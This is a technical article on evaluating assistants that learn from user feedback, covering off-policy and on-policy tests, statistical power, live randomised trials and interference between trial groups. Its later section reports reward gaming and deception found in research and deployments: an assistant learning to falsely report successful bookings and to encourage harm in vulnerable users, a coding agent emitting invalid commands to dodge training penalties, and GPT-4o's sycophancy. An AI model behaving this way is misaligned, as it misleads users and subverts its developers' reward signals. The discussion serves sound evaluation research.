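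The random share has to be large enough for replay. If an assistant randomises 5% of 10,000 requests among five styles, it logs 500 random choices, and replay keeps about 100 of them. Choosing each style with equal probability is not always best. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) gives an example in which uniform logging with 1,000 events often produced estimates near the extremes, while a better-designed log was much more accurate. A developer who expects future versions to write shorter answers should include more short answers in the random share.

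This approach can test a system that learns which style suits which user, but not one that learns to write differently, because the updated model's "short answers" differ from the ones users rated.

### When one log both trains and evaluates

Even a log that meets both conditions can give inflated results if the researcher uses it both to train a system and to evaluate it. Suppose an assistant can answer in ten styles, and users like each of them exactly half the time. The log has 20 reactions to each style. By chance, the most popular style in the log will have an approval rate of about 67% on average. A system that learns from this log will choose that style, and an evaluation on the same log will show a gain of about 17 points, even though the true gain is zero.

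Ying, Hao and colleagues (2022), in *On the Reuse Bias in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, named this problem. If B is the log and π_B is the policy learned from it, then

reuse bias = E[ Ĵ_B(π_B) − J(π_B) ]

where Ĵ_B is the importance-weighted estimate from the same log and J is the true value. They prove that the bias is never negative when the system picks the policy that looks best on the log. Under mild conditions, even one small training step makes it positive.

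In the example, increasing the data to 2,000 reactions per style shrinks the false gain to about 1.7 points. But Ying and colleagues argue that more data alone cannot remove the bias in general, because their upper limit on the error does not fall to zero once the policy has moved away from the logging system. An upper limit shows only how large the error could be, so this does not prove that some bias must remain.

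Evaluating on data that was not used for learning avoids this bias, as the stepwise off-policy protocol does with its held-out requests. The bias can return if a reward model trained on the log is used both to guide the learning and to score the result, because the system may have learned to exploit that model's mistakes.

In AMemGym, Cheng and colleagues use "reuse bias" more loosely, to mean the distortion from testing an assistant on conversations it did not take part in. No system in that test learns from the log and is then scored on it, so there is no reason to expect overestimation, and the off-policy scores were sometimes higher and sometimes lower than the live ones. Splitting the log would fix the bias that Ying and colleagues describe, but it would not help in AMemGym because both halves would still contain another assistant's conversations.

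## What each test costs and how small a gain it can detect

Using a log test to shortlist systems for a live test is worthwhile only if the log test is much cheaper. Both tests must also be precise enough to detect the systems' gains, which were very small in MemoryBench.

### Counting the work

Suppose a researcher compares K systems using N training requests and T test requests, and runs the whole test set S times per system. Let d be the time to record one training dialogue, w the time a system takes to store or train on it, and a the time it takes to answer one test request. The total times are:

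Off-policy, one final test: N·d + K(N·w + T·a)

Stepwise off-policy: N·d + K(N·w + S·T·a)

On-policy: K(N·d + N·w + S·T·a)

(In practice w and a differ between systems, so the researcher adds up each system's own times.)

The on-policy test costs (K − 1)·N·d more than the stepwise one, because each system needs its own dialogues. Storing the dialogues and repeating the test cost the same under both protocols. Plotting a curve instead of taking one final score adds K(S − 1)·T·a under either protocol, so someone who compares an on-policy curve with a single off-policy score will mistake the cost of the curve for a cost of live testing.

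The on-policy batches also have to run in sequence, because the system must learn from each one before the next begins, whereas a researcher with enough machines can record a whole log at once.

Sharing a log doesn't always save this much. In MemoryBench's open group, 500 of the 1,478 requests come from Locomo and DialSim, which need a separate log for each system, so even the off-policy test has to produce those dialogues K times.

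### One run on the academic tasks

Ai and colleagues measured how long each system takes to store a dialogue and answer a request. MemoryOS took 15 to 21 seconds per case to store dialogues, depending on the type of task, compared with about 0.2 seconds for A-Mem. Their table gives the unit as iterations per second, but it must be seconds per case, because they treat the numbers that way in the text and describe MemoryOS, which has the largest numbers, as the slowest at storing dialogues.

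The academic group has 1,212 requests, about 970 for training and 242 for testing. Weighting the published times by the mix of task types gives a rough estimate of how long a full run takes. The time to record a dialogue is not published, so the estimate assumes 10 seconds per dialogue, or 2.7 hours for all 970.

| | A-Mem | MemoryOS |
|---|---|---|
| Storing 970 dialogues | 3 min | 4.9 h |
| Answering the test set once | 7 min | 8 min |
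| Off-policy, one final test | 10 min | 5.0 h |
| Stepwise off-policy, ten tests | 1.2 h | 6.2 h |
| On-policy, ten tests | 3.9 h | 8.9 h |

The two off-policy totals leave out the 2.7 hours for recording the log, which all the systems share.

For A-Mem, the on-policy run takes 3.7 hours longer than the off-policy run with one final test. About an hour of that difference, or 28%, comes from testing ten times instead of once. If each dialogue took only 5 seconds to record, that share would be 43%. For MemoryOS, storing the dialogues takes more than half the time even in the on-policy run, so using logged dialogues saves a much smaller share of the total time.

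### When a system slows down as it learns

These estimates assume that storing the last dialogue takes as long as storing the first, which was not true of Mem0. Ai and colleagues gave it 2,347 conversation sessions from the television series *The Office*, which DialSim uses as background material. Its speed was steady at first, then fell until each entry took more than 20 minutes, and they stopped it after 12 hours. MemoryOS stored the same sessions in half a second, although it was much slower than Mem0 at storing feedback dialogues.

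Mem0 had similar trouble with 1,200 legal dialogues in which the simulated user had copied a response. It took over 10 hours to store them and then about 22 minutes to answer each request. At that speed, one pass through the roughly 240 legal test requests would take 88 hours, and a ten-point curve would take more than a month. A short trial with 100 dialogues might not reveal this, so a timing trial should fill the memory to its final size.

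A time limit, such as MemoryBench's one day for on-policy runs, tends to exclude the systems that do the most processing on each dialogue. If that processing helps them use fresh feedback better, the on-policy results will not show it, and the fastest systems will look like the best. The missing results also make it harder to check whether the two protocols agree, because rankings can be compared only for the systems that finished.

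Researchers can reduce this problem by running every system on a smaller set of requests that the slowest one can finish. If speed matters to the product, they can instead give each system the same number of hours and score what it has learned by then. In either case, if a system did not finish, they should mark its result as missing and report its running time.

### What the tests cost in money

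For AMemGym, Cheng and colleagues give costs per simulated user:

| | Cost per simulated user |
|---|---|
| Generating the user's history and questions | $0.40 |
| GPT-4.1 playing the user | $0.17 |
| DeepSeek-V3 playing the user | $0.02 |
| Running GPT-4.1 as the tested assistant | about $13 |

A run of GPT-4.1 with all 20 users costs about $260, and simulating the users adds only $3.40. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the extra cost of on-policy testing is negligible, but they count only the user simulator as extra. In the off-policy arm, the assistant reads a finished conversation instead of writing its own replies, so the true difference also includes the cost of those replies.

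In Continual Learning Bench, one run through all six tasks cost between $7.6 and $62.8, depending on the system. Asawa and colleagues ran eleven of their twelve systems five times, which brought the total to about $1,500, not counting the stateless controls. They write that testing every model with every memory system would have cost thousands of dollars more.

The memory system can also cost more than the agent that uses it. Rathi and colleagues, who work for Mem0, reported the two costs separately for the 600 tasks in DolphinBench. With GPT-5.6-Luna, the agent cost about $60 in most configurations. Mem0 added $35, while Supermemory, a competing system, added $282 and had the lowest accuracy of the five options. A budget based only on the model's price could therefore be several times too small.

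### How much of a difference could be chance

MemoryBench divides the DialSim questions into three sets, each with about 17 test cases. Each answer changes a set's accuracy by 1/17, or 0.059. On questions about *Friends*, A-Mem scored 0.294 and the model without memory scored 0.176, a difference of two answers.

Locomo has about 50 test cases. The model without memory averaged 0.376 and A-Mem 0.415, a lead of 0.039. The scores varied widely from question to question, with standard deviations of 0.423 and 0.471. If the two sets of answers were independent, the standard error of the difference, which measures how far it typically strays from the true value, would be:

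√(0.423²/50 + 0.471²/50) ≈ 0.09

A-Mem's lead is less than half a standard error. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.14 to 0.21, so the data are consistent with anything from a substantial loss to a large gain.

A similar difference can be convincing on another dataset of the same size if the scores vary less. On MemoryBench's legal questions, also with about 50 test cases, the model scored 0.037 higher with keyword search over messages than alone. The scores had standard deviations of only 0.06 to 0.07, so the lead is 2.8 standard errors.

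Before running a test, a researcher can calculate how many cases it needs. The usual target is 80% power, which means that the test would detect a real difference of the chosen size four times in five, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference. The number of cases is

n = 7.85 · (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂) / δ²

where δ is the difference to detect, σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations, and ρ is the correlation between the two systems' scores on the same requests. If the systems answer different requests, ρ is zero. If they answer the same ones, ρ is usually positive, because a hard question tends to be hard for both. Subtracting one score from the other on each request then removes much of the variation. The table uses the Locomo standard deviations.

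| Correlation | Cases needed to detect 0.04 | Smallest difference 50 cases can detect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (different requests) | about 1,970 per system | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | about 990 | 0.18 |
| 0.8 | about 400 | 0.11 |

The full Locomo dataset has 1,986 questions. An unpaired analysis would need nearly all of them to test each system, while a paired analysis could leave half or more for training. The correlation between the systems' scores can't be calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, so researchers should also publish the scores on individual requests to let others do a paired analysis.

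*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Wang (2025), who found that pairing made comparisons several times more powerful, and Messing (2026), who found that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

### Repeated answers and many comparisons

Asking a system each test question several times can also increase precision if its answers vary. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites an example from Miller (2024) in which the smallest detectable difference falls from 13.2% to 7.5% as the number of responses per question rises. This would not help in MemoryBench, where the model always chooses the most probable next word and would give nearly the same answer each time.

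Even when answers vary, ten answers to one question contain less information than one answer to each of ten questions. The library *evalci* (2026), which helps researchers compare models statistically, warns that treating repeated answers as independent makes the standard error too small. The design effect shows by how much the variance increases:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of answers in each group and ρ is the correlation within a group. In *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), models attempted each coding task 13 times. The design effect ranged from 2.4 to 12.4, so in the worst case 13 attempts at a task gave little more information than one. Increasing the power of the test would have required more tasks rather than more attempts at the same ones.

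Questions about the same user form a group too. AMemGym collects 2,200 answers per system, 110 for each of its 20 users. If the correlation within a user were only 0.1, the design effect would be 11.9, and the 2,200 answers would give about as much precision as 185 independent ones. Adding users would improve precision more than adding questions about the same 20.

Comparing many systems raises the risk of finding false differences. Eight systems make 28 pairs, so at the usual 5% level a researcher should expect one or two false differences even if all the systems are equally good. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compared six models on 1,497 shared questions and found that claims about their ranking held up only with both pairing and a correction for multiple comparisons. To compare seven memory systems with one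 control while keeping the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%, a researcher using a simple correction needs about 59% more cases than without one.

### Why one on-policy run is not enough

Adding test cases makes one trained system's score more precise, but does not show how much the score would vary if the system were trained again. In an on-policy run, one early misunderstanding can affect hundreds of test answers.

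Let τ be the standard deviation between complete runs, σ the standard deviation between test cases, R the number of runs and T the number of test cases. If every run uses the same test cases, the variance of the average score is approximately

τ²/R + σ²/T

Suppose σ is 0.4 and τ is 0.03. With 1,000 test cases, the second term alone gives a standard error of 0.013. The full standard error is 0.033 after one run and 0.018 after five. With only one run, even a million test cases could not reduce it below 0.03. To detect a difference of 0.04 between two systems with 80% power, a researcher would need about nine runs of each on the same test cases.

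In Continual Learning Bench, Asawa and colleagues ran the full-context method with GPT-5.4 five times on 19 software problems. Total reward averaged 10.1 with a standard error of 1.96, which implies a standard deviation between runs of about 4.4. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same method had a standard deviation of only 0.5. A researcher who ran each system once could easily have ranked either one higher.

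A stateless control's score can vary by chance, but Asawa and colleagues ran theirs only once. They report the same standard errors for gain as for reward, which treats the control's score as exact. In poker, the controls for four methods using GPT-5.4 ranged from 81 to 142 big blinds (the game's basic betting unit), a spread larger than any of the four gains. Some of this spread may come from differences in how the methods present the problems. Repeating the control would show how much is due to chance.

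Each repetition of an on-policy test should use a new order of requests, new random seeds and, if possible, a new sample of simulated users. Within each repetition, the researcher can give two systems the same order and users and compare their results as a pair. Pairing removes less variation here than with a fixed log, because the conversations diverge as the systems learn.

An off-policy test also needs to be repeated. A plain retrieval system may give the same result each time it runs on the same log, but the log is only one sample of possible conversations, and a different system might score better on a second log. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), who prefer Welch's t-test to the bootstrap for comparing the final scores of a few runs. The bootstrap, which resamples the results, gives too many false positives when there are few runs.

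### How averaging can change the winner

Ai and colleagues combine datasets with different scales using min-max scaling and z-scores. Min-max scaling turns a score x into (x − min)/(max − min), where min and max are the lowest and highest scores on that dataset. A z-score is (x − mean)/SD, where SD is the standard deviation.

Suppose System A scores 0.04 higher than System B on right-or-wrong questions, where scores range from 0 to 1 with a standard deviation of 0.45. System B scores 0.2 higher than System A on essays, where scores range from 1 to 9 with a standard deviation of 0.8.

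| | A's lead on questions | B's lead on essays | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max | 0.040 | 0.025 | A |
| Z-score | 0.09 | 0.25 | B |

A few terrible essays can stretch the range and make ordinary differences look small under min-max scaling. Z-scores give those differences more weight.

This is why the winner in MemoryBench's open group depends on the scaling method. Embedding search over whole dialogues leads the control by 0.006 with min-max scaling but trails it by 0.050 with z-scores, while the other five systems keep their ranks. Embedding search does better on Locomo, where scores vary widely, and the control does better on writing tasks, where scores vary less.

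The right method depends on how much each kind of improvement matters to users. A researcher should choose one before seeing the results and also report each dataset separately. If the winner changes with the method, the test has not established an overall winner.

### Choosing the best point on a curve

Stepwise and on-policy runs also produce a series of scores, and reporting only the highest tends to overstate performance. Suppose a system learns nothing and each of its ten scores has a standard error of 0.02. If the errors are independent, the highest score will be about 0.031 above the true value on average. Scores from the same test set are usually correlated, which reduces the bias to about 0.022 if the correlation is 0.5. Both figures are much larger than the best memory system's lead on MemoryBench's academic tasks, which was 0.003.

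Comparing this highest score with a control tested only once makes the gain look real. The simplest solution is to commit in advance to the last score, or the average of the last three. If the developer wants to deploy the best version, they can choose it using a separate set of requests and then score it once on the held-out test set. Choosing the best of several systems creates the same bias, so the winner also needs a new test.

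### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose a developer has eight candidate systems and 150 hours of computing time. All are about as fast as A-Mem in the academic example, and the standard deviation between live runs is 0.03. To screen them, the developer records two logs, tests every system once on each log, and keeps the top four. This takes about 8 hours.

The developer then runs the four finalists and one randomly chosen rejected system live. Testing three times during each run instead of ten shortens the run from 3.9 hours to 3.1. Nine runs of each of the five systems take about 139 hours, bringing the total to 147. The table compares this plan with running everything live.

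| Plan | Live runs per system | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| All eight live, ten tests per run | 4 | 0.059 |
| All eight live, three tests per run | 6 | 0.049 |
| Screening, then five live, three tests per run | 9 | 0.040 |

These figures assume that one comparison between two systems has 80% power and that differences between runs are the main source of error. With so few runs, the true thresholds are slightly higher. About half of the improvement over the most expensive plan comes from testing less often.

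The shortlist has four places because the design that performed best live in AMemGym came fourth in the off-policy test. A smaller shortlist would allow more runs per system but increase the risk of excluding the best one. Testers also need to decide in advance how to handle slow systems, because a finalist as slow as MemoryOS would take about 8 hours per live run, and nine runs would use almost half the budget.

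Running one rejected system live alongside the finalists checks the screening. If it beats them, the screening based on the log was wrong, and the other rejected systems need live runs too. A loss is weaker evidence for the screening than a win is against it, because when one of the four rejected systems is the best, a random choice finds it only a quarter of the time. The developer can improve the odds by choosing the rejected system whose score from the log is most likely to be too low, such as one that asks users questions before it answers.

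## Testing in a live service

The final comparison can use real users instead of the simulator. In the strongest version of this test, researchers randomly assign users to an assistant that keeps learning or to a frozen copy of it, then compare the two groups on outcomes that were not used to train the assistant. Random assignment makes the groups alike except for chance, so a difference larger than chance would produce comes from what the assistant learned.

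### Setting up the trial

1. Freeze a copy of the whole system, including its weights, prompts, stored notes and search index.
2. Choose the unit of assignment, such as a user, a team or a company, and assign the units at random.
3. Set the interval between updates for the learning version.
4. Keep one group on the frozen copy for the whole trial, and a small group on it even after the learning version becomes the standard product.
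5. Write down the main outcome and the conditions for withdrawing an update before the first user takes part.

The frozen copy can read the notes it had at the start but cannot add new ones, so the difference between the groups measures the value of what the assistant learned during the trial. Comparing the assistant with a stateless control would instead measure the value of all its stored experience.

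The unit of assignment should match how the system shares what it learns. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, stores facts about each repository (the shared files of a software project) and separate notes on each user's preferences. *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot* (GitHub, 2026) explains that a memory about a repository can help anyone with permission to read that repository. If two colleagues on one project were in different groups, one could benefit from repository memories created through the other's work. A test of these memories should therefore assign whole repositories to groups.

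The interval between updates must be long enough for feedback to arrive. A programmer may reject a code edit within the hour, while a mistake in a contract can take weeks to be noticed. If the model is updated weekly, a complaint that arrives after three weeks is about a version three updates old.

Suppose the frozen copy resolves 70% of requests and the tester wants to detect a rise to 72%. For 80% power, each group needs about 8,100 independent requests. If each user sends 20 requests and the correlation within a user is 0.1, the design effect is 2.9, so each group needs about 23,400 requests from 1,170 users.

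When the whole learning group shares one assistant, the trial contains only one run, and adding users does not replace repeating it. A company can get more runs by dividing the group among several copies that learn separately, although each copy then gets less feedback. The problem is smaller when the assistant keeps a separate memory for each user, because each memory develops independently.

Frequent updates also create many chances to accept a bad one. If none of a year's 52 weekly updates helps, a company that tests each at the 5% level should still expect to accept two or three. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) compares rules for accepting successive updates to an AI data analyst. Under one rule, the current and proposed versions run on the same new cases, and the update is deployed only if a lower confidence bound on its gain is above zero. To keep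 the yearly risk of any false acceptance at 5%, the company could test each weekly update at about the 0.1% level, but each test would then need about two and a half times as many cases.

### What companies have measured

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic ran an early version of the loop with paid crowdworkers instead of the public. It retrained the assistant about once a week on fresh comparisons between the assistant's responses, and served several versions at once to keep the responses varied.

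They also trained two models with identical settings on datasets of equal size. One dataset held about 44,000 of the original comparisons. The other was split evenly among original comparisons, comparisons of responses that a scoring model had picked as the best of several, and comparisons from the weekly loop. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the model trained on the mixture. The amount of data cannot explain this preference, but the selected responses may have contributed to it along with the fresh feedback.

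The code editor Cursor updates its models far more often. Its Tab feature suggests a programmer's next edit, and *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) describes training it on whether users accept its suggestions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes applying a similar method to Composer, the company's coding agent.

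In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta trained a reward model on a million logged examples to predict whether a user would give a chatbot's response a heart emoji, or "love" reaction. They then trained three versions of Llama 3 70B, giving this prediction no weight, a moderate weight or a high weight.

Two other trials come closer to comparing an assistant that learns with one that doesn't. *InitGen* (2026) tested an assistant with and without rolling updates. The assistant suggests questions for users to ask. GitHub compared Copilot with and without its memory, and Blockchain.News reported the results in *GitHub Copilot Gains Cross-Agent Memory System in Public Preview*.

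| System | Traffic | Updates | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | Over 400 million requests a day | Every 1.5 to 2 hours | Previous model, before and after | 21% fewer suggestions, 28% higher acceptance rate |
| Cursor Composer | Billions of tokens per update | About every 5 hours | Randomised | Edits kept +2.28%, dissatisfied replies −3.13% |
| Meta's chatbot | At least 1 million prompts per group | One training run per version | Randomised | Love reactions +9.7% (moderate) and +28% (high) |
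| InitGen | About 4 million suggestions per group in the main trial | Rolling | Randomised | Click-through rate +20.1% |
| Copilot memory | Not published | As agents work | Randomised | 90% of proposed code changes merged, against 83% |

The Tab result is weaker evidence than the others because Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report no random assignment. A change in the editor or its users could have affected the acceptance rate. The rate can also rise because the model stays silent more often. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25 and silence earns nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

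0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model should make a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The published percentages imply that users accepted almost the same number of suggestions as before, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. Users probably gained fewer interruptions, not more useful edits.

Composer's A/B test assigned users to versions at random, so changes over time can't explain the difference between versions. But the test measures kept edits and dissatisfied replies, which probably overlap with the user reactions that Composer trains on, and Jackson, Trapani and colleagues give no margins of error.

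Han and colleagues assigned users at random but calculated significance as if every prompt were independent. Love reactions numbered about 1,000, 1,097 and 1,280 per million prompts, and a few enthusiastic users could account for many of them. A design effect of only 1.2 would make the 9.7% rise non-significant at the 5% level, whereas the 28% rise would remain significant with a design effect of up to about 9. Each version also learned from a log before the trial began, so the trial measures the result of off-policy learning on real users but not the effect of repeated updates.

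The Copilot result is the best evidence here that stored experience helps in a real service. A developer who merges a change has accepted finished work, which is a stronger sign of approval than a click or an emoji. The memories come from work on the code as well as from users' corrections, so the seven-point difference is not due to feedback alone.

*Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) introduces LOFA, a method for training shopping assistants, and tests it on a fixed log from the retailer JD.com rather than on live users. LOFA first trains Qwen3-8B to rank the purchased item highly. It then has the model answer logged requests again, and uses the users' later messages to correct the new answers. On held-out shopping sessions, the model ranked the purchased item first 42.1% of the time, up from 26.8%. It also resolved 60.2% of the issues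 users had raised, up from 54.7%, as scored by a judge model. However, the shoppers had chosen their purchases after seeing the old agent's recommendations. Only a live trial could show whether shoppers would buy more, or be happier with what they bought, after seeing LOFA's recommendations.

### When the groups share data

Random assignment does not prevent one version of the assistant from benefiting from what the other learns. Suppose learning raises an assistant's success rate from 60% to 70%, but the "frozen" copy searches a store that the learning version keeps updating. If the frozen copy gets half the benefit, it scores 65%, and the measured gain is 5 percentage points instead of 10.

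Sharing feedback can even reverse the result when both versions learn. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) call this problem symbiosis bias in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*. In an invented example based on their model, assistant A resolves 57% of requests before learning and assistant B resolves 60%. A starts lower because it asks questions that annoy some users, but those questions also draw more informative feedback. Learning from everyone's conversations with A adds 10 points to either assistant, while learning from everyone's conversations with B adds 2, and half the conversations add half as much. If a test splits users evenly and both assistants learn from all the feedback, each gains 6 points and B leads by 66% to 63%. If each instead served everyone and learned only from its own conversations, A would reach 67% and B 62%.

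| | A | B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each assistant serves everyone | 67% | 62% | +5 |
| Half the users each, one shared log | 63% | 66% | −3 |
| Half the users each, separate logs | 62% | 61% | +1 |

Sharing the log changes A's measured lead by γ_B − γ_A, where γ_A and γ_B are the gains from a full set of A's and B's conversations. Here the change is −8 points. B appears better because it benefits from A's questions without the drawbacks of asking them. A developer who then gave B to everyone would lose that feedback and end up with 62%.

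Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, prove when such reversals occur for several programs that choose repeatedly among a few options. Sharing data reverses the expected result when the worse program does badly because it explores too little, but not when it does badly because it explores too much.

They also propose a check for trials that expand gradually, as is usual. If overall performance falls as the apparent winner gets more users, it may actually be worse. In the example, the average success rate falls from 64.5% when B serves half the users to 62.5% when it serves 90%. The check requires the mix of requests to stay stable during the expansion, because harder requests would also lower the average.

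Brennan and colleagues found signs of the bias in a trial on a large recommendation service. The trial assigned versions by country, and a quarter of the test received a new version that showed users more recently published content. Users in the other countries also began to consume more recent content, especially where their interests overlapped with those of users who had the new version. This is a correlation between countries, but it is consistent with the effect spreading through the shared training data.

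Separate logs are the most direct remedy, but as the example shows, each version then learns from less data than it would in full service, which hurts the better learner more. Groups of unequal size make the comparison worse, so a company can compare two equal groups and leave its remaining users out of the trial.

Another option is to assign people who make similar requests to the same arm of the trial. An accounting firm's staff might share drafts and ask about the same clients, so assigning the whole firm together prevents much of the leakage. The results are less precise, however, because the trial has fewer independent units. In simulations with 100 users, Brennan and colleagues found that grouping users reduced the bias less than separate logs did, but avoided the new bias that comes from having less data. Splitting the recommended items as well as the users reduced the bias most in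 their main comparison. This could work for an assistant that recommends products, but not for open-ended writing, which has no catalogue of items to split.

*Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (Si, 2023) keeps the shared log but weights its entries. A model predicts how likely each entry is to have come from each version, and each version gives more weight during training to entries like its own. In Si's simulations, this method had less bias and variance than other methods. With free text, the model might identify the source of nearly every response, and weighting would then amount to keeping separate logs.

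Switching everyone between versions at different times also avoids simultaneous sharing. But a user may act on Monday's advice on Wednesday, after the switch, and the mix of requests may have changed by then. The tester would also have to save and restore the learning assistant's state at each switch.

### Users and requests that change

Users also learn over a long trial. They may discover that the assistant gives better answers when they attach a document, or they may stop reporting a fault because earlier reports changed nothing. Fewer complaints in the learning group could therefore mean that the answers improved or that users gave up reporting faults.

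Random assignment accounts for changes that affect both groups equally, such as a busy season, but it does not separate improvements in the assistant from changes it causes in users' behaviour. A tester can separate the two at the end of the test by having both versions answer a fresh sample of requests from each group. In the invented results below, independent reviewers score the answers from 0 to 1.

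| | Frozen copy answers | Learning version answers |
|---|---|---|
| Requests from the frozen group | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Requests from the learning group | 0.65 | 0.71 |

The groups' scores differ by 0.11 (0.71 against 0.60). Of this, 0.06 comes from the learning version, which scores that much higher on either set of requests. The other 0.05 comes from requests that are easier to answer well. Better requests may be a real benefit of the new assistant, but the developer should not expect them immediately from new users.

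Some people will stop using an assistant they dislike. Comparing only the satisfaction of those who remain can make the worse version look better, so the analysis should include everyone originally assigned to each version and measure task completion or continued use as one of the outcomes.

Changing requests also make the gain harder to interpret. If tax rules change in January, the frozen copy's answers get worse while the learning version picks up the new rules from users' corrections. The gain grows, but updating a reference document might have produced the same improvement. A third group, with routine document updates but no learning from feedback, would show how much feedback adds beyond those updates. Plotting each group's score separately also shows whether the gain grew because the learning version improved or because the frozen copy declined.

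Stored experience can go out of date. Copilot's memories include citations to the code they describe, and its agents check those citations before using a memory. A trial can test such safeguards only if it runs long enough for the code or the users' wishes to change.

### When approval rises and answers get worse

Training a system on user approval makes the responses users approve of more common. These are usually better answers, but users may also approve of flattery, agreement or a false report of success, and each further round of training can make such responses more common still.

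Han and colleagues observed this trade-off at Meta. They scored helpfulness with a separate reward model trained on the preferences of expert annotators. Compared with the version that gave no weight to love reactions, the score fell by 4% with a moderate weight and 16% with a high weight. The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% with the moderate weight and 2.8% with the high weight, because users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation. With the high weight, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye to people who had not finished. Both versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as before.

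Before this experiment, the prediction of love reactions had looked very reliable. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with changes in live reactions, but the company had not trained those versions to raise the score. In the new trial, the prediction still correctly indicated that love reactions would rise, but it could not show that other qualities would fall.

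A randomised trial can miss the same problem if its main outcome is approval. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), one of several changes was an extra training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting this behaviour.

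OpenAI's tests on prepared questions had looked good, and users in a small A/B test had liked the update. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) in its release process, and it released the update. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes an earlier statement in which the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Users probably did like the model at first, as the A/B test indicated.

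In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when such training continues. They ran a live loop with simulated users, and in each round trained the model to make thumbs-up responses more likely and thumbs-down ones less likely. Llama-3-8B-Instruct began to behave harmfully within a few rounds.

In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users gave poor ratings when the assistant mentioned the error, so it learned to report a successful booking. In another, it encouraged drug use and other harmful behaviour in users who wanted approval for such behaviour. When only 2% of users rewarded this encouragement, the assistant learned to recognise them and treated the others normally.

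A small random check could easily miss those users, since someone who reads 50 conversations from different users has a 36% chance of seeing none from the vulnerable 2%. Scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often did not change. Mixing safety examples into training improved scores on those tests but left much of the harmful behaviour in place. When the researchers used another model to filter out harmful conversations, the booking assistant stopped lying but began to talk users out of booking.

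Because the users were simulated, these experiments show what can happen but not how often it would happen in a real service. Williams and colleagues call one of their other settings unrealistic. The booking example, however, requires only that users can't see whether an agent has done what it reports, which is often true in real services.

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues are more optimistic about live training. They argue that people with real work to do expose tricks that would earn a high score in a simulation. Composer learned two such tricks. It deliberately produced invalid tool commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because training discarded those examples. Later, it asked clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. The company fixed both faults in the reward, and found the second by monitoring how often Composer edited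 code. Real users can help expose faults they notice, but in this case the company also relied on a measure other than their approval.

Other evidence suggests that users often do not notice sycophancy. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices solved problems using either a more or a less sycophantic chatbot, and their ratings of its helpfulness and reliability mostly did not reflect the difference. One participant gave the less sycophantic chatbot a low reliability rating because it had rejected the participant's mistaken theory. Training on ratings like this would teach an assistant to agree with such mistakes.

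A fixed log can contribute to this problem, as it did at Meta, but it may not show how severe the problem would become, because it contains no user reactions to the new false confirmations or flattery that a later version produces. A reward model fitted to the log may even score these responses highly, since they resemble ones that users liked.

Measures that do not depend on approval can expose the problem under either protocol, provided they examine the updated system's own responses:

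- For tasks with a checkable result, a program can confirm that the booking exists or the refund went through, whatever the user thought.
- For advice and writing, experts can compare answers from both versions without knowing the users' ratings. The sample should include extra conversations with people who seem distressed or unusually dependent on the assistant.
- For sycophancy, a tester can ask the same factual question with users who believe opposite answers, and count how often the assistant changes its answer to match.
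- For tricks nobody has anticipated, simple counts of behaviour, such as goodbyes, questions and attempted edits, can reveal a sudden change.

A model can also rate whole conversations for sycophancy. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4 to rate flattery and agreement separately, each from 1 to 9. On average, conversations with GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o across 30 tasks leaned towards flattery and agreement. Agreement is a fault only when the user is wrong, so it helps to include cases with a known answer. The developer should keep all these measures out of the training reward, or the assistant may learn to satisfy them too.

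### Rollback, consent and privacy

A live test exposes people to versions nobody has used before. Cursor reduces the risk by running its own coding tests on each new version of Composer before release. A company can then give the update to a small share of users and expand the release only if the separate measures stay within preset limits. For example, it might withdraw any update after one confirmed false report of a payment, or if expert scores fall by more than 2%.

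Reverting to the earlier model can take longer than detecting the fault. OpenAI monitored its update over a weekend, changed the system prompt late on Sunday and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It now treats problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when A/B results look good.

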